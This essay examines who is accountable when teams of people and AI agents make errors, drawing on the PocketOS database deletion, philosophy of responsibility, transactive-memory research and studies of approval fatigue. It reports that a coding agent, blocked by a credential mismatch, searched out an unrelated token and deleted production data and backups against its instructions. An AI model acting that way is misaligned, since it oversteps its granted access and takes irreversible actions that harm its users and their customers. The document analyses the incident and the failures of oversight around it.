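# Who is accountable when mixed human and AI agent teams make errors

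## What does it mean to be accountable for a team's error?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running commands, rather than only answering questions. Companies now use agents alongside their staff to write software, screen loans and run daily operations. A mixed team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents whose work jointly produces an outcome. When the outcome is harmful, several of the team's members and suppliers may have contributed to it, and it can be hard to say who should be held accountable. Psychologists have studied how such errors arise in teams, while philosophers and lawyers have studied what it takes to be responsible for them.

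A deletion at PocketOS, a small American company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, shows why the question is hard. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live bookings and was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Anysphere's programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete storage, and the agent used it to delete a volume that held live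 data. The deletion took nine seconds. It also destroyed the backups, which were stored in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on 27 April.

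At least four parties contributed to the loss. Anthropic's model generated the command, although its instructions forbade destructive commands that nobody had requested. Anysphere's advertised guardrails against such commands did not stop this one. A Railway engineer conceded in the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway's interface for programs carried out deletions at once, whereas its dashboard for human users allowed 48 hours to undo them. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Crane replied "Didn't give it access, it found it" when critics told him that he had given the agent too much access, according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

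The two companies that spoke publicly do not agree even on the facts. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which users can narrow to one environment, and says that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Going by that list, Crane is wrong about environments but seems right about operations, because nothing on it except a login scheme for third-party apps would have limited a token to managing domains. When the data came back, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either of the other two companies (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

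### What kind of team is it?

Researchers do not agree on what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. The difference matters in practice because a vague label leaves users unsure of their own part in the work. The paper cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when a human had to take over.

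*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a consultant gives feedback on work that the agent plans and carries out, and an observer mostly watches. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer could make a very capable agent ask before every step. Under the rules at PocketOS, the human was supposed to approve anything destructive, but the access available to the agent made him, in effect, an observer who learned of the deletion afterwards.

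"Team" is used just as loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 studies from 53 experimental papers and coded each team by how its members depend on one another, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how they communicate. Most of the studies fell into five types.

| Type of team | Members | How they work | Who leads | Studies | Example |
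|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | In turn, in different roles | One member | 18 | AI suggests a label for an image, person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All together, in different roles | Shared | 11 | Human pilot and photographer with an AI navigator |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in different roles | One member | 6 | Cooking game in which each controls different steps |
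| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth, in the same role | Shared | 4 | Two players on one side in a car-football game |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All together, in the same role | Shared | 3 | People and an AI agree on quiz answers |

The leadership column matters most for accountability. In 24 of these studies one member was in charge, usually the human, so there was at least an obvious candidate to answer for a mistake. In the other 18, no member had final authority. Hughes and Habli warn that a finding from one type of team may not apply to another. Their sample is also limited, because their search ended in April 2025, games were the most common setting, and no experiment put several people together with several AIs. PocketOS fits none of the five team types well. One person had handed over a whole task, and the agent acted on live systems, whereas the typical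 assistant in the experiments only makes recommendations.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the quarrel over PocketOS arises because "responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) analyse the sentence "A is responsible for O", where A is an actor and O an occurrence. Building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

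An actor is causally responsible if it was a cause of the occurrence, even a minor one. One suggested test is the NESS condition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. In the PocketOS case, one such set contains the agent's command, a token with the power to delete, and an interface that executed the command without delay or confirmation. Together these were enough to destroy the volume, and it would have survived if any one of them had been missing. Each therefore counts as a cause, and so do the choices of the people and companies behind it. Causal responsibility is a good starting point for an investigation, but the investigation shouldn't end there, because almost everyone involved is causally responsible.

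Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Their example of a role nobody can fill is a driver who must take over instantly from an automated car. Legal responsibility, or liability, means that someone can be punished or required to compensate others, under rules that differ between countries and kinds of claim.

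Moral responsibility has more conditions. An event is attributable to an actor who helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a duty or of the care owed to others. Crane plainly could choose where to keep the token. He says he had no idea that it could delete volumes, but whether he could reasonably have foreseen this depends on how much of a supplier's documentation a small company ought to read. Foreseeability is easier to establish for Railway, which knew what its own tokens could do.

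Causal responsibility is necessary for liability and moral attribution, and a breached duty is usually necessary for liability and blame, but neither is sufficient. Porter and colleagues also insist on specifying O, and they distinguish an AI system's outputs from the decisions of people and institutions, and both from the consequences. With these distinctions, PocketOS may be responsible for storing the token and Railway for the instant deletion, though neither alone caused Saturday's disruption at the rental counters.

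### Answering to someone

Accountability, in the sense that matters for a team's error, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, as Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, to mean deserving blame.) The actor can be an individual or an agency, according to Bovens (2005), and the forum can be a particular person, a public body or the general public. The process mostly takes place after the event, as the later restatement in *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes clear, and it begins with the duty to give reasons.

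Under this definition, a person can be accountable without being at fault, as when a manager answers for a subordinate's mistake, or at fault without being accountable to anyone. The PocketOS case contains several accountability relationships, some working better than others. Crane had to face his customers, and spent the Saturday rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway explained itself publicly within days and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, but its forum was mostly a crowd on social media, which can embarrass a company but cannot order it to pay. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, and a court would have more power.

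### Many hands, or none

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, since large programs are also the work of many people in several organisations. Porter and colleagues regard AI as a worse case of the same problem. Having many contributors can dilute blame, but it can also leave the nearest person with all of it, a pattern Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

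Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in 2004. We hold people responsible only for what they can sufficiently know and control. A machine that learns acts on rules that its maker did not write and that its operator cannot predict. Neither of them then meets the conditions, and the machine cannot take their place, so harm occurs for which nobody is responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. With many hands, responsible people may exist and the trouble lies in finding them and weighing their shares; in a gap a complete investigation would still come back empty. (Logicians have since given gaps an exact definition as a property of decision structures.)

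How convincing Matthias's argument is depends on what someone must foresee to be accountable. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would delete this volume on that Friday, but the danger of a coding agent running a destructive command was familiar enough that Anysphere advertised protection against it and PocketOS had a written rule on it. If foreseeing the type of harm is enough, there is no responsibility gap in the PocketOS case. The argument is still convincing where the type of harm is new, or where the people who might have foreseen it could not have prevented it.

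In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice in which people ask for reasons, express blame and demand repair, and he thinks it can extend to new technologies as it has to other hard cases. His account usefully corrects the view that responsibility is a fixed list of conditions, but it is less helpful to a rental firm that needs to know which of four companies to write to.

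In contrast to Matthias, Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* that many parties are typically responsible for a harm that AI causes, and that the real challenge is how to deal with so many. His description fits PocketOS better than Matthias's does. But as the standard of foresight loosens, more parties count as responsible and being responsible means less. Even when many parties are responsible, few may be accountable if each can point to the next and no forum can compel any of them to answer.

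*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, preprint) describes how companies may hide behind an AI system's complexity and independence to avoid blame, and it treats any talk of transferring moral duties to the system as illegitimate. It argues that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless we accept that responsibility can disappear. Matthias would answer that it sometimes does, so the paper's conclusion needs a separate argument that somebody met the conditions for responsibility in the case at hand.

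### Can the agent answer for itself?

Most scholars say that AI systems cannot be accountable. Porter and colleagues note that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they can have neither legal duties nor liability. The dominant view in philosophy is that they are not moral agents either, which different writers attribute to a lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues argue instead that AI systems do not act voluntarily, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Companies are not conscious either, but the same framework counts them as responsible because their agency comes down to that of their members, who can choose.

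Some philosophers do allow that machines could be accountable or responsible. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that an artificial agent can be accountable as the source of a harmful act without being responsible in the full human sense, and that the fitting sanctions are to modify, disconnect or delete it. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), tentatively defends the view that AI systems could qualify as responsible agents, much as corporations do, if they met conditions of moral agency. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to meet those conditions or some arrangement transferred the liability to others. Tigard's flexible practice also leaves room for holding machines responsible in some ways.

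The PocketOS agent did give something like an account. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Crane called this a confession. But a language model composes such an answer after the fact, and the answer need not match the process that led to the command. The answer also has few consequences. Anthropic can retrain the model and Anysphere can restrict the tool, which would satisfy Floridi and Sanders, but the agent has no money to compensate a rental firm and no standing to lose, so the rental firms need a person or a company to answer for the error and bear the consequences.

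## How does a team learn who knows what when some members are AI agents?

Railway's engineers had the knowledge that could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but Crane and the agent did not. Teams usually manage divided knowledge through a transactive memory system, which consists of what each member knows and a shared sense of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1985 to explain how couples remember things, and Wegner developed it into a theory of groups in 1987. The idea matters for accountability because people decide what to check partly by what they believe someone else has already covered.

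### How people learn each other's expertise

In a blackout, only one member of a couple needs to know where the candles are, as long as the other knows whom to ask. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares this to a set of separate computers, each with a short directory of what the others have stored. In 1995 Wegner divided how such a system works into three steps. Members learn who knows what (directory updating), pass new information to the member whose field it is (information allocation), and later use the directory to plan how to find it again (retrieval coordination).

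Suppose a designer in a small firm receives a letter about a tax deadline. She knows that her colleague Omar handles tax, so she forwards the letter to him without studying it. When the director wants to know the deadline two months later, he asks Omar. This arrangement saves everyone else from reading about tax. But if Omar gave up the tax work last year and ignores the letter, nobody has read it.

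Wegner and colleagues describe several ways people fill in their directories of who knows what. With strangers, they start from stereotypes about age or sex. Later they agree on duties, so whoever offers to pay the bills becomes the couple's source on money. They also judge expertise from what the other person reveals. For example, someone who likes the zoo seems likely to know about animals. They also notice who had access to a piece of information first, for longest or most recently.

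The 1991 paper tested these ideas on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their partners and others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences without talking. The sentences contained items from seven categories, such as food, history and television. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which categories and gave the other pairs no assignments. After a five-minute jigsaw puzzle, each person wrote down alone what they remembered, and the researchers counted the items that at least one member of the pair had recalled. Couples recalled 31.40 items on average and strangers 27.64 when no categories were assigned. When categories were assigned, couples recalled 23.75 and strangers 30.14.

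The couples apparently already had their own division of what each partner would remember. On average, they agreed on which partner was the greater expert in 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for pairs of strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. When given a plan that conflicted with it, they sometimes followed the plan and sometimes their own division. Wegner and colleagues warn that such a change can cause lapses in which each partner leaves an item for the other to remember. A company also imposes a new division on an old one when it gives an AI agent part of an established team's work. The size of the effect in a word-memory test is a poor guide to its size in offices, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the members being a couple.

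### Measuring a shared directory

Researchers cannot directly observe people's knowledge of who knows what, so they usually ask about its effects. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, developed a 15-item questionnaire and tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. The questionnaire measures specialisation (members hold different knowledge and recognise one another's fields), credibility (they trust what the others know) and coordination (they divide the work effectively).

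Teams with stronger transactive memory systems tend to perform better, according to a review by Lewis and Herndon (2011). They trace this research to a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which groups learned an electronics assembly task. Groups whose members trained together remembered more of the task and performed better than groups whose members trained separately.

Members can score high on such a questionnaire and still be wrong about each other. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* distinguishes accuracy, how true members' beliefs about each other's expertise are, from sharedness, how far members hold the same beliefs. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) measured consensus and accuracy separately in established work groups. The distinction matters for errors because a whole team can agree that somebody is handling a matter when nobody is.

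Akgun and Toker extended Lewis's components to people who work with generative AI. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), their questionnaire adds the user's view of the AI's ability to think and remember. The answers record users' impressions of the AI, which may be inaccurate even when a whole office shares them.

### Filling in the entry for an agent

Each of Wegner's ways of learning about a colleague works less well when the colleague is an AI agent. The stereotype of a computer as a machine that calculates exactly and forgets nothing is a poor guide to a language model. The team also learns less from agreed duties, because a person who offers to do the accounts usually has some idea of whether they can, whereas an agent may accept the job whatever its chances of success. One of 14 knowledge workers interviewed for *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske,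 Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) said that AI "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't".

People can judge a colleague's expertise from what the colleague reveals because human skills come in clusters. An accountant who can prepare a company's tax return can almost certainly add up a column of figures. An AI agent may do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder, a pattern *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) calls "jagged capabilities". Handling one contract well is therefore weaker evidence that an agent will handle the next one well than it would be for a human lawyer. The paper leaves open whether people's ideas about an AI match its actual strengths and weaknesses.

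An AI agent's fluency also makes it harder for teammates to judge what it knows. Listeners can reasonably infer that a person who discusses a subject at length and in its own vocabulary has studied it, but a language model can write that way about subjects it gets wrong.

Even an accurate entry can go out of date without anyone noticing. When a new colleague replaces an old one, the team knows it has to learn what the new person can do. But a supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or screen, and what the team has learned then applies to the old model. At PocketOS, the agent combined one company's tool with another company's model, so a change by either company could have altered its behaviour. Release notes help only if they reach the people who rely on the ability that changed.

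Team members also cannot assume that an agent still has the information they gave it earlier. One worker told Meske and colleagues, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again." Interviewees thought that the AI built up a useful picture of them and their task within a session, but they had to explain everything again at the start of the next one. A human colleague who had attended last week's meeting would remember at least part of it.

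### Passing information on and getting it back

For the second and third steps, the agent needs a directory too. Meske and colleagues found that their interviewees knew much more about the AI than it had recorded about them. The AI could not tell which subjects they already understood, and it did not approach anyone unprompted. Information mostly travelled one way, as people pasted in text or uploaded files and received an answer. One interviewee contrasted this with human colleagues, who come to him when he has the relevant expertise.

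An agent without a record of its colleagues' expertise cannot send a warning to the right person. Whoever managed PocketOS's credentials needed to know about the credential mismatch, and a human newcomer would probably have asked who that was. Unlike the assistants in the interviews, the agent showed initiative, but it did so by searching for another token. Not knowing whom to tell is more dangerous when an agent is more independent, because an agent that can act on a guess has less need to stop and ask.

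People have to realise that an AI agent holds useful information before they can ask for it. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that clinicians may never receive information an AI holds if they do not know to request it, and recommends training them to draw it out.

Software could supply some of this knowledge. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents keep profiles of one another's capabilities and records of which combinations of agents suit which tasks, and consult both when they divide up work. A developer could add profiles of people. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that AI could map expertise for the whole team, since human groups often overlook what their own members know. However, such a map needs the same upkeep as a human directory, and colleagues can only correct the entries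 they can see.

The interviewees had found a partial remedy. They trusted AI to polish text whose content they had already vetted, but said they verified facts that were new to them. By contrast, one admitted that she simply assumed her supervisor was right. Meske and colleagues propose adding "trust markers" to the theory, so that a person's entry for an AI includes a reminder to check. The proposal is sensible but rests on what 14 regular users said about their own habits. People may verify less than they say (the evidence on over-deference comes later), and a marker is useful only as long as it flags the tasks on which the current model fails.

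Researchers have not settled whether a mixed team can form a full transactive memory system. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, considers it not evident that it can. For finding errors, it matters more which steps of such a system work than whether the team qualifies as one. People can learn a fair amount about an agent by using it, but whether information gets from the agent back to the right person depends almost entirely on what its developers and employers have built.

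### What happens when an AI joins the team?

Psychologists study how groups pool knowledge with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by combining what they know. Suppose three people must choose between two suppliers. Everyone knows the same four facts in favour of the first supplier. Six facts favour the second, but each person knows only two of them, which the others don't know. Each person therefore counts four facts against two and prefers the first supplier, although by sharing what they know they could count six against four and choose the second.

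Groups often fail at this. Members bargain over their initial preferences, talk mainly about facts everybody already has, and favour information others can confirm. If an AI agent replaces one of the three people and nobody asks for its two facts, the count is four against four and the second supplier loses its advantage.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 215 people in 81 teams a hidden profile, a task in which knowledge is spread unevenly among the people in a team. Some teams were all human, and the others also had an AI member built on ChatGPT. The researchers centralised the relevant knowledge in the AI in some of these teams and gave it uneven knowledge, like the people's, in the rest. Teams with a centralised AI decided more accurately than the human teams. Teams whose AI had uneven knowledge did not, although the AI moderately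 reduced the usual failures of discussion. Videos and chat records showed new problems in these teams, including mistrust of the AI and poor use of its information.

The centralised AI succeeded partly because a team that can consult one well-informed member has less information to pool. An agent at work may be nearly as well informed if it can access every relevant document. More often, some of the relevant information is in a customer's phone call or a colleague's memory, and then the less encouraging result is the better guide.

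*Leading Teams in the Digital Age* (Larson, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment at Northwestern University on how existing teams incorporate an AI. In the experiment, 63 teams (149 people) completed one round of problem-solving and creative tasks by themselves, then two more rounds with a newcomer called Vero. Vero was introduced to participants as an AI, but a hidden person operated it from a script. Larson randomly assigned each team a Vero that worked on the task itself, only supported teamwork, or did both.

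Members' expectations of an AI teammate influenced how the new transactive memory system formed. Vero held a distinct place in that system, and the quality of the system that included Vero helped to predict how the team communicated. Larson's teams responded less well to Vero when it helped only with teamwork and did no work on the task, perhaps because they had no chance to see whether it was good at it. They did not object to help with teamwork itself, so the result is consistent with *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review that reports benefits when AI supports teamwork directly, for example by helping members to allocate resources and keep track of the situation. Because a person played the AI, the experiment provides evidence about how people receive an artificial colleague but not about how they cope with a real model's uneven ability.

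Hospital staff are a harder test because they already have well-defined specialisms. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with an AI in a simulated clinical setting. Getting information from the AI was associated with proposing new hypotheses and speaking up with concerns or suggestions in higher-performing teams, but not in lower-performing ones. Getting information from human colleagues was associated with fewer new hypotheses and less speaking up, regardless of the team's performance.

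The researchers did not assign anyone to ask the AI, so the result does not show that nurses should consult each other less. Good teams may have known when to ask the AI and what to do with the answer. Members may also turn to one another most when they are stuck or want to confirm what they already think. The result is still evidence that adding an AI will not by itself fix a team that communicates badly.

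### How an agent changes the talk between people

People learn about each other's expertise mainly by talking about it, according to *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, a review of 64 studies by Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021). An AI agent can reduce opportunities for this talk by answering questions that colleagues used to ask each other. Meske and colleagues' interviewees often went to the AI before going to a person. A new employee who does this for six months may get good answers and still not know which colleague understands the billing system.

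Limited direct measurements also suggest that teams communicate less when one member is an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), team members had separate roles in controlling a craft, and in some teams an AI controlled thrust. Teams with the AI communicated less often (P = 0.048) and for less time (P = 0.015) than human teams. Within the mixed teams, the AI talked more than the people, so the people's share of the smaller total also fell. The sample was small, and the difference in frequency only just passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. More open communication rules increased talk in both kinds of team, which suggests that managers can influence how much teams communicate.

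The content of the talk may change too. *Out of sync* (2026) cites a study by Nixon on how an artificial teammate reshapes human communication in small-team decisions, which uses the term *social cost* in its title. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), an experiment that paired about 2,300 people with either a person or an AI agent, hypothesizes that people talk to agents more about the task and less about anything personal. An agent needs no reassurance, and nobody has to negotiate with it to avoid conflict. According to the paper, personal talk contributes to psychological safety, the shared belief that members can take risks in front of each other, and people who lack that belief are less willing to admit errors or propose untested ideas. A team could therefore become more efficient at its tasks but take longer to learn that something has gone wrong.

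Less communication does not always hurt a team. The review in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* places more weight on whether communication is timely and structured than on how much of it there is. A team benefits if an agent spares it twenty routine messages and the one about a failed backup still arrives.

An agent can also affect how people talk to one another without replacing any conversation. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that people in teams picked up an AI's wording and used it among themselves. Cohesion, which the researchers inferred from pronouns, was strongest in teams with an unhelpful AI that sounded robotic, apparently because members could easily treat it as an outsider. When an unhelpful AI sounded human, members found it harder to treat as an outsider, and cohesion was low. Borrowed wording could also mislead colleagues about expertise, because someone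 who repeats an agent's technical terms may seem to understand them.

### Does AI help hide who has which expertise?

Written work has long been one of the best clues to what a colleague knows. A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble can be used to test whether AI weakens this clue. Between May and July 2024, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 of its professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, and expert evaluators scored the results without knowing which condition each came from.

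The evaluators also rated how technical each proposal was on a scale from one to seven. Among people who worked alone without AI, research staff tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff tended to write market-oriented ones. This difference largely disappeared among people who worked alone with AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that a department has equal numbers of research and commercial staff, and that without AI 70 percent of research staff and 30 percent of commercial staff write technical proposals. A manager who reads an unsigned technical proposal can infer a 70 percent chance that a researcher wrote it, because 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7. If AI moves both groups to 50 percent, the chance falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 50 percent, and the manager can no longer infer anything about the writer's field from the proposal.

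Pairs changed in a similar way. Without AI, their proposals tended to cluster at the technical or the commercial end, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute to one partner dominating. With AI, they formed a single cluster. The coefficient used to detect two peaks fell from 0.564 to 0.482. A flat distribution scores about 0.556, so the two peaks were faint even without AI, and the evidence from people working alone is more convincing.

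The blurring did not make the work worse. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on quality, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Employees who rarely developed products also improved with AI, matching teams that included someone experienced. This benefits the company, but a colleague who wants to know whom to ask about a new formula can no longer tell who is experienced from a competent proposal.

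The experiment did not ask anyone to guess a writer's expertise, so the loss of information is an inference from the proposals. Colleagues can also judge expertise from job titles and conversations. But another result suggests that writers may know less about what they submit. Each participant or pair produced five initial ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37 percent in the conditions with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that people absorb ideas less deeply when they develop them with AI. Many participants took more than three quarters of their final sentences from the tool's output.

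If that explanation is right, it directly affects accountability, because an accountable person has to be able to explain the work. A manager can learn more by asking the writer why the proposal rejects the obvious alternative than by rereading the proposal.

### A check that nobody made

A team can leave a check undone when its members are wrong about who knows what. In an invented example, a small lender employs Ana, who approves loans; Ben, who is responsible for compliance; and Carla, who runs the computer systems. An AI agent reads every application and writes a summary. In the spring it compares applicants' payslips with official tax records, and Ana sees it catch two forgeries. She and Ben conclude that the agent verifies income.

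On 1 June the supplier installs a new version, which checks the tax records only if the customer turns that function on. Carla receives the release note but does not know that anyone depends on the comparison. The summaries still contain the line "income consistent", which now means only that the payslip agrees with the application form. Ana relies on that line when she approves loans. Ben could look up the tax records, but he sees no reason to repeat the agent's work. By the end of August the lender has handled 1,200 applications, 12 of them with forged payslips. The missing comparison is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the checks provided.

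Ana and Ben would have done well on a questionnaire about their transactive memory, because they agreed on who did what, trusted the agent on good evidence, and worked together smoothly. But their shared belief about who did what had been false since 1 June, and several parties could have discovered this.

| Party | What it had | What it lacked | How it could have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
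| Supplier | Knowledge that the comparison had stopped | Knowledge that this lender relied on it | Reword the line in the summary |
| Carla | The release note | Knowledge of what Ana and Ben relied on | Forward the note to them |
| Ana | The full file on each loan | News of the new version | Open the agent's log for one loan |
| Ben | Access to the tax records | News of the new version | Ask Ana or Carla how the agent verified income |
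| Agent | A log with no tax query in it | A record of what its colleagues expected | List its sources in each summary |

Whether Ben caught the fault would have depended on what he checked. If he had tested 20 of the 1,200 files at random for forgeries, he would have had about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). If he had checked a single application's log to see whether the agent had consulted the tax records, he would have found the fault at once, because the query was missing from every file. Ana could have done the same in a few minutes, but neither had any reason to doubt an arrangement that had worked in the spring. Carla had the news in writing, but nobody had told her whom it concerned.

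## When do people defer too much to an AI agent?

Ana trusted the lender's agent because it had caught forged payslips in the spring, and nothing in its later summaries looked wrong. People also accept an agent's work when a warning sign is on their screen. Over-deference means accepting an AI agent's output or action when one's own judgement or the available evidence should have led to rejection. Under-checking means examining work too little to find any errors. A developer who reads a risky command, has good reason to doubt it and approves it anyway has over-deferred, while one who approves it without reading it has under-checked.

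Many companies require a person to approve an agent's actions and expect that person to answer for them. This makes sense only if the approver would notice a bad action and stop it.

### Automation before agents

Long before AI agents existed, researchers knew that people struggle to supervise automation. Automation in industrial plants took over routine control and left the human operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge (1983) called this ironic because automation meant to remove the problems of human operators could enlarge them. People are bad at watching a process in which little happens, and she thought this true of "even a highly motivated human being" (quoted in *Ironies of automation*, 2020, a later summary of her paper). An operator who has to take over from a failing machine also needs more skill than before, but gets less practice.

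Psychologists later named two parts of the problem. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, as when a ship's officer stops looking at the radar because the autopilot has never failed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence, as when an officer keeps following the electronic chart after a lighthouse appears on the wrong side of the ship. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the studies of both and explained them in terms of attention. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both problems affect beginners and experts, and simple practice or training does not cure them.

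A developer working with an agent has the same divided attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the same person must both pursue a goal with the agent and supervise it, while it produces text faster than anyone can read. They also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that supervision requires. The second claim is plausible but rests largely on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use. The direct evidence on agents mostly concerns attention over minutes or hours.

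### Clicking "approve"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews these actions instead, the default on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

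Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. About 17 percent did so early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise each action less as approval requests pile up. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a human had approved. Humans blocked six that auto mode would have allowed, and the remaining 110 would have got past both.

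The experiment may overstate how careless people are. The testers worked in a practice environment on code that was not theirs, so they had nothing to lose from a deletion. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. It is also unclear how closely they resemble people who use coding agents every day, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text and as developers in a chart caption. The decline over a session may also reflect which testers saw the dangerous prompt late. Unless the vendor placed it at random, those who saw it after 50 others may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

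Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly, because auto mode lets its agent run for longer without interruption. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) wanted outside confirmation of some of Anthropic's other safety claims but readily accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them behave safely. Prompts would still look ineffective even if the effect were considerably exaggerated, because a group three times as vigilant as these testers would still have approved the command more often than not.

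Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts (the earlier article put it at 93 percent), and Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex. But a high approval rate is not enough to show that users defer too much, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and most approvals are therefore correct. If one command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Someone who approved 97 percent would refuse more commands than necessary, but could still approve the ones they should refuse.

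The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, and it concerns what the user wants to build. Many of these rejections probably express a preference for a different approach rather than a concern about danger. Still, these users have not given up their judgement altogether, and they seem to use it when the agent asks about something they understand and care about.

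Other users have stopped most of the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

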